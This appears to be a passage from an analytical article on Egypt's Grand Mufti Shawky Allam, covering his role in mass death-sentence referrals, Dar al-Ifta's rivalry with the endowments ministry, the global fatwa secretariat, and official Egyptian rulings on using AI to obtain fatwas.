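| Matay police station, Minya | 529 (March 2014) | 37 death, 492 life imprisonment |
| Adwa police station, Minya | 683 (April 2014) | 183 death, 4 prison terms, 496 acquittals |
| Istiqama Mosque, Giza | 14 (June 2014) | 6 death, 8 life imprisonment |
| Rabaa sit-in, Cairo | 75 (July 2018) | 75 death |

The trials were very short. In the Matay case the judge held one hearing of about 30 minutes and referred all 529 people two days later, according to CIHRS's *Al-Minya mass death penalty*, a statement by eleven Egyptian rights groups. He did not let the defence cross-examine prosecution witnesses. Defence lawyers boycotted the single hearing in the Adwa case, and Human Rights Watch (2014) called that trial cursory and one-sided.

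Allam's review could not have corrected this. He and his advisers had 35 days between the Matay referral and the verdict, which meant reviewing about fifteen defendants' cases a day on top of their other work. Even with more time, they would have been reading a file to which the defence had contributed almost nothing.

The number of death sentences fell from 529 to 37 after the court had considered Allam's opinion, the AP reported in a story carried by Fox News (2015). Whether his opinion caused the drop is unclear, because his advice was secret and, rights groups complained, the judge never explained how he had picked the 37. An appeals court later overturned all 37 death sentences and ordered a retrial.

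The secrecy also makes his critics' claims hard to verify. Attia writes that Allam once approved hundreds of executions without objecting to one, and cites Human Rights Watch for a total of more than a thousand. That total appears to count referrals, not approvals. Amnesty International's *Egypt sentences a further 183 people to death* reports that courts referred 1,247 men to him in the first half of 2014 and then upheld the death sentences of 247. Allam may have approved far more death sentences than the courts upheld, but these figures don't show whether he did.

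Egypt Independent's *Egyptian Grand Mufti* dates the referral of the 75 defendants to 28 July 2018. The court sentenced all of them to death that September. In June 2021 Egypt's highest appeal court, the Court of Cassation, upheld 12 of the sentences and reduced 31 to life imprisonment. In *سابقة خطيرة* ("A dangerous precedent"), the journalist Ahmed Sultan (2021) objected that leading opposition figures now faced execution with no appeal left. He also cited rights groups' counts of more than 100 executions since Sisi came to power.

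### The opinion on Mohamed Badie

One of Allam's opinions did become public. In June 2014 a court in Giza referred Mohamed Badie, the Brotherhood's leader, and 13 others to him over deadly clashes near the Istiqama Mosque in July 2013. News that Allam had advised against executing them came out on 7 August. The only evidence was the unsupported word of a national security officer, according to Ahram Online's *Mufti says insufficient evidence to execute Brotherhood leadership* (2014).

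The court sent the case back and told Allam to reconsider, a step that Reuters called unprecedented in VOA's *Egypt's Mufti Rejects Brotherhood Leader Death Verdict*. One of the three judges complained that Allam had weighed the evidence, which was the court's job, instead of giving a religious opinion. Negm replied that Islamic law obliged the mufti to review all the evidence, and that Allam would do the same if asked again.

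Negm had the stronger argument. Islamic law sets its own standard of proof for taking a life, so a mufti can't say whether it permits an execution without examining the evidence. The court's position was also weak, since Reuters also reported that one of its judges had refused to sign the June decision. That is hard to reconcile with the legal requirement of unanimity.

On 30 August the court gave Badie and seven others life imprisonment and sentenced the six fugitives to death. Egypt Independent reported the outcome without saying how Allam had answered the second time. Hands Off Cain, a group that campaigns against the death penalty, credited him with commuting Badie's sentence, which he had no power to do. The court spared the eight men in the dock, as he had advised, but it didn't accept his reasoning that the evidence was too thin for a death sentence, since the evidence against the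 six fugitives was no stronger.

The opinion did not clear Badie either. The Minya court had already confirmed a death sentence against him in the Adwa case, after receiving an opinion from Allam that remains unpublished.

### Moderate scholar or state cleric

A 2018 profile in Arab News described Allam as a moderate who renounced fanaticism, and one in Open said he could help calm relations between faiths because he insisted on reading religious texts in the light of present conditions. The dog ruling fits this favourable view, as does his permission for women to work abroad without a male relative. The Istiqama opinion is stronger evidence than either, because he applied a rule about doubt in favour of the government's most prominent enemy a year after the coup, and a court rebuked him for it.

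He also had the training for such work. According to the biography in *الفتوى والإفتاء*, drawn from Dar al-Ifta's own publications, he taught in Oman for much of the 2000s and earned his doctorate at al-Azhar's Faculty of Sharia and Law in Cairo. The degree is therefore less likely to have come from Cairo University than that university's library catalogue suggests.

Attia argues that Allam gave religious legitimacy to most of what the government did after July 2013. Her best examples are his rulings on voting and the Brotherhood. She also reports that a newspaper article he published in June 2016 copied two pages from Sayyid Qutb, the Brotherhood's most famous ideologue. Such copying would be especially embarrassing for a scholar whose office was tracking extremist writing.

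She sometimes overreaches. She says that Allam refused the title of martyr to those who died in the 2011 uprising, but the words she quotes allow people to use the title as a prayer, provided they don't claim to know God's judgment. On the death sentences, his office replied that the law required the referrals and that the judges decided. That is correct as a description of the law, but it omits that a referral lets a court tell the public it has consulted the country's senior mufti, whatever his secret opinion contains. In their statement on Minya, the rights groups blamed the judges and did not accuse Allam.

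### The television list of 2017

Dar al-Ifta could also side against parts of the government. On 15 November 2017 the state's media regulator, whose members Sisi had appointed, published a list of the only 50 scholars allowed to give fatwas on television. Al-Azhar and Dar al-Ifta had compiled the list together (El Taki, *Rivalry for Religious Dominance in Egypt*, 2017). They left out everyone from the Ministry of Religious Endowments, including the minister, and Sisi's religious adviser, Usama al-Azhari.

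The ministry responded the next day with two lists of its own, one of 21 scholars for fatwas, including the minister and al-Azhari, and one of 115 for general religious programmes. Gaber Taye, a senior ministry official, said the three institutions should have cooperated and that there was no need for lists.

Allam's office sided with al-Azhar in a direct contest between al-Azhar and a ministry. An office that simply took instructions from the government would hardly have shut out a minister and a presidential adviser. But it risked less than this might suggest, because the state already favoured a restriction and the dispute was over who would benefit from it. The regulator wanted fewer voices on air after some lurid fatwas about sex and marriage, and a restricted list also protected Dar al-Ifta's position against freelance preachers.

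Al-Azhar said it objected to al-Azhari because his doctorate was in theology and a mufti needs one in law. Some of the 50 had no doctorate. El-Tayeb's own doctorate is in creed and philosophy, and he served as Grand Mufti from 2002 to 2003.

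## The General Secretariat, and Allam's views on fatwas and technology

Dar al-Ifta worried about unqualified muftis abroad as well as on Egyptian television. In response, it set up the General Secretariat for Fatwa Authorities Worldwide, a Cairo-based association of fatwa bodies that Allam headed from its founding in December 2015.

According to Kashmir Observer, his adviser Ibrahim Negm had said at an earlier conference of muftis in Cairo that the delegates might set up a general secretariat, centres to monitor extremist fatwas, and training for aspiring muftis. El-Tayeb told the same conference that leniency towards fatwas declaring Muslims unbelievers had led to "murder and bloodshed", according to The Jordan Times' *Muslim forum in Egypt urges moderation in issuing fatwas*.

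Negm later explained the reasoning in an article for Egypt's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Fatwa On the Cusp of Global Awareness* (2019). He thought condemning extremist fatwas would never get rid of them, and that official fatwa bodies had to organise together instead. He assumed, without giving evidence, that people drawn to extremist preachers would listen to official muftis if they heard more from them.

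Allam convened 25 muftis in a closed meeting, where they unanimously approved the association's rules, according to Dar al-Ifta's *The General-Secretariat of Fatwa Offices Worldwide holds its first meeting*. A supreme council of all the members sets strategy and meets once a year. The Secretariat advises other fatwa bodies, helps Muslim countries and minorities to set up their own, and draws up standards for who may be a mufti and how muftis should work. Its listed functions do not include disciplining members who ignore the standards.

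Allam presided over the council and Negm was secretary-general. Dar al-Ifta's *Unanimous Decision* records that the executive council gave Negm another five years in 2024. The decision was made at a conference that opened two weeks before Ayyad replaced Allam.

The Secretariat has more than 80 member institutions and individuals, according to Mohamed Mahmoud Habib, a researcher at Dar al-Ifta's media centre, in IslamiCity's *Fatwa in the Age of AI*. Muftis, ministers and scholars from more than 100 countries attended its July 2024 conference, according to the Egyptian Gazette's *Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta launches 9th int'l Fatwa Conference* (2024).

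The association has an international membership but depends on Egypt. Dar al-Ifta supplies its president and organises its conferences, and Sisi has been the conferences' patron. Egypt Today (2017) described that year's conference as part of the president's call to renew religious discourse. These ties make the association unlikely to contradict the Egyptian government. Al-Azhar also had some influence, at least at the start. In October 2016 the Secretariat adopted el-Tayeb's opening speech as part of its roadmap, according to Dar al-Ifta's *Dr. al-Tayyeb's Statement Approved as Part of the Overall GSFAW Roadmap* (2016).

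Allam also acted as both a religious leader and a state official on his foreign trips. In June 2023 he gave a lecture at the University of Belgrade's law faculty, published as *Lecture by His Eminence, Dr. Shawky Allam* (2023). He offered condolences on behalf of the Egyptian government and people for two mass shootings, and praised Sisi's "successful historic visit" to Serbia the year before. Such courtesies are normal for a visiting official. He also told his hosts that people respect religious leaders partly for "their renunciation of political and worldly ambitions".

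### Declarations and results

The Secretariat's 2017 conference made 19 recommendations, including a database of trusted fatwas from around the world, an international fatwa protocol and a separate system for family cases. At the 2018 conference, Allam announced a global charter with a code of ethics and criteria for issuing fatwas. He said it would help to "face chaos in the field of fatwas", according to Ahram Online's *Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta launches World Fatwa Index* (2018). The same conference urged muftis to spread accurate fatwas on social networks and to consult economists, doctors and other specialists.

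Delegates adopted these texts or Allam announced them, but it is harder to show what members did about them afterwards. A charter that cannot be enforced affects only the muftis who choose to follow it.

The staff of the Global Fatwa Index, which Allam announced in 2018, collect official and unofficial fatwas and look for patterns in them. In Belgrade, Allam said its purpose was to measure moderation and hatred. According to Mugtama's *Fatwas in the digital world*, a review of the years 2018 to 2021 drew on 2.6 million fatwas from 24 countries and filled three books totalling nearly 600 pages. The 2023 report ran to 200 pages and documented 15,000 fatwas from 23 countries. The size of the gap suggests that the two reports counted different things. The index can only describe fatwas, although Ahram Online reported that it was meant to regulate how they are issued.

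Two smaller projects also reached launch. The Secretariat named 15 December, its anniversary, as an international day for issuing fatwas. In 2022 Allam announced FatwaPro, an app for Muslims in the West, as reported in Dar al-Ifta's *Egypt's Dar al-Ifta 7th Intl. Conference comes to a successful close*.

The database probably did not exist four years after delegates asked for it. At the 2021 conference, Egypt's communications minister, Amr Talaat, said digital technology could make a database of all fatwas possible, according to Watani International (2021). He also suggested virtual academies to train muftis.

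In *Egypt's Dar al-Ifta announces the establishment*, the office's notice of the Secretariat's founding, Allam said the new body would open a fatwa training academy, send delegations abroad and create a website in ten languages. Dar al-Ifta later reported that he had announced an international academy for preachers and muftis and a scholarly journal. Neither announcement gave student numbers or an opening date. Dar al-Ifta's website is now available in eight languages and links to a distance-learning site, so parts of the plan may have gone ahead under Dar al-Ifta's name.

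Ayyad seems to have seen the problem. He told the Secretariat's 2025 conference that the value of such meetings lies in the practical steps that follow them.

### What a fatwa requires

Since leaving office Allam has explained his method on *Bayan lil-Nas* ("A Statement to the People"), a programme on the Egyptian channel Al-Nas. On 18 September 2026 he said that a mufti does more than pass on rulings. The newspaper Al-Dostor reported what else he thinks a mufti must know:

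- legal theory, which covers how scholars derive rules from the sources;
- legal maxims, which are short general principles such as "hardship brings ease";
- the history of Islamic legislation.

A mufti learns these from specialist teachers, and Allam said they take years to settle in the mufti's mind. Even then, the mufti doesn't reach certainty. A sound fatwa rests on recognised legal reasoning and on what he judges most probable.

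Allam gave an example of such reasoning on the same programme in October, citing the medieval jurist al-Qarafi, who separated what the Prophet did as a messenger of God from what he did as a mufti or judge. When the Prophet told his companions to pray as they had seen him pray, he was setting a rule for all Muslims. Al-Dostor reported Allam as saying that other acts belonged to a particular role and setting, so a scholar shouldn't treat every one of them as binding on everyone.

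The standard textbook case is that of Hind, a woman who complained to the Prophet that her husband was a miser. He told her to take from her husband's money what she and her children needed. If the Prophet was speaking as a mufti, any wife in her position may do the same, but if he was ruling as a judge, she must first go to court. Muftis have to decide which reading the evidence supports. Allam said that this leaves room for fresh reasoning where a question allows it, and that Islamic law takes account of how societies develop.

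On 4 September, Allam had discussed how a mufti should understand the facts of a case. Veto reported that he said, as he had in office, that the mufti should call in experts when a question needs specialist knowledge and question them until he understands it. Allam said the mufti need not answer in the same sitting, because understanding every side of a problem can take days or even months, and he saw the delay as a sign of care.

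This is hard to reconcile with the thousands of fatwas that Dar al-Ifta issued every day, though it fits the difficult problems that reached the Grand Mufti himself. It also doesn't explain how a trainee on the telephone can tell when an ordinary-sounding question is difficult.

### Allam on digital technology

In office, Allam favoured putting fatwa services online, but his recorded statements on the subject are short. He opened the Secretariat's August 2021 conference, "Fatwa Authorities in the Digital Age", by telling delegates that their mission was to move towards issuing fatwas digitally and to create modern digital fatwa bodies. He then addressed one message each to Sisi, the delegates and the Egyptian people, but Dar al-Ifta's summary of the speech, *Fatwa Authorities in the Digital Age* (2021), does not give their content.

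The pandemic had made the subject urgent. Negm wrote in *Fatwa in the digital age* (2021), an article for Egypt's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, that lockdowns had stopped in-person meetings and that fatwa bodies had responded by launching platforms and social media pages. Sisi told the delegates that al-Azhar and Dar al-Ifta had issued about two million fatwas online in 2020.

In February 2023 Allam led a session on social media at a conference of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah. He called the platforms a blessing from God if people use them properly, and said their spread had raised new legal questions for scholars to study, according to Dar al-Ifta's *Egypt's Mufti heads keynote session at IIFA 25th Conference in Jeddah* (2023).

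He does not appear to have issued a ruling on artificial intelligence (AI). His remarks about years of training and months of study described human muftis and did not compare them with software, so they do not amount to a ruling on AI.

Other speakers discussed AI at the conferences Allam presided over. In 2021 Talaat, speaking for the prime minister, suggested using it to sort online fatwas and to offer fatwas on demand around the clock. At the October 2023 conference, "Fatwa and the Challenges of the Third Millennium", Abdullah Beig, a US-based AI expert, called AI "an evolution of human capability" and urged the audience to work with technology leaders so that their ethics would shape it (Dar al-Ifta, *AI is an evolution of human capability, AI expert confirms*, 2023).

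Negm (2023) called for prudent regulation and ethical boundaries in *Fatwa and the Challenges of the Third Millennium*, his preview of that conference. He went further in *Religiosity in the Digitalized Age*, where he saw no inherent conflict between Islam and AI. He thought AI might help interpret religious texts or offer personal spiritual guidance, but left open whether it could capture the depth of religious experience. Negm was writing as an adviser, and Allam may or may not have shared his opinions.

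On 24 June 2023 the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, met Allam during a state visit to Egypt and said that India would set up a centre of excellence in information technology at Dar al-Ifta. Modi's office gave no budget or opening date (PMO India, 2023), and it is unclear whether the centre ever opened.

### Al-Azhar's system and the rulings under Ayyad

Egypt's first official AI project for fatwas belonged to al-Azhar and not to Dar al-Ifta. Al-Azhar's fatwa centre announced it in January 2020, less than three months after a government department in Dubai had launched a similar service. Tsourlaki (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence on Sunni Islam's Fatwa Issuance in Dubai and Egypt*, interviewed two of the centre's employees, who described three stages:

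1. Staff collect existing fatwas and store the ones they approve. Where a fatwa departs from the centre's line, a mufti writes a "corrective" one to replace it.
2. A user types a question, and the software offers the stored fatwa whose wording comes closest.
3. A mufti contacts the user afterwards to check that the answer fits.

Such software retrieves old answers and does no legal reasoning. Tsourlaki feared it would turn the mufti into a clerk and exclude views the centre disliked. She had grounds for the second fear, since one interviewee said the system would "leave no space for wrong ideology".

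As of March 2022 the system was still not working, and Dubai had switched off its own. Tsourlaki concludes that al-Azhar rushed its announcement because Egypt and the Gulf states compete for religious authority over Muslims in the West. The timing fits this explanation, but she notes that Egyptian researchers had been working on the idea with al-Azhar scholars since 2013, so the project may just have been slow.

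She also surveyed 55 English-speaking Muslims on Facebook. Fifty-three said they would not trust a fatwa issued by a computer, although 19 of those would still follow it. The sample is small and self-selected, so it is weak evidence of what Muslims in general think.

Dar al-Ifta ruled on using AI to obtain fatwas after Allam had left office. Ayyad issued fatwa number 8784 on 22 September 2025 in response to someone who often put religious questions to AI applications, according to Dar al-Ifta's *حكم استخدام تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI) في الاستفتاء*. According to the English version, *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, AI is permissible in itself and the ruling on its use depends on the purpose, but Muslims may not rely on it for fatwas. Dar al-Ifta reasons that AI's answers may be right, wrong or contrary to established rulings, and that they rest on no sound method. AI also cannot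 weigh the facts of a case or adjust to time, place and personal circumstances, which matters because rulings based on custom change when the custom does.

Most of these objections concern how well the software of 2025 performed, so better software would weaken them. Dar al-Ifta even acknowledges that some applications match human experts at certain tasks. But the fatwa's conditions for a mufti include being a legally accountable Muslim of upright character, which software could not satisfy by becoming more accurate.

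Ayyad has also ruled against relying solely on AI to interpret the Quran, according to *Can Muslims use AI to interpret holy Quran?*, Ata's article in Gulf News. But he does not want muftis to avoid the technology, and the Secretariat devoted its August 2025 conference to training them for the age of AI. The recommendations in *Egypt's Grand Mufti Announces the Recommendations of the 10th International Fatwa Conference* (2025) include teaching muftis to use AI, developing AI tools for "moderate fatwa", warning the public against unreviewed AI applications, and directing people to accredited institutions instead. Dar al-Ifta took much the same approach to television in 2017.
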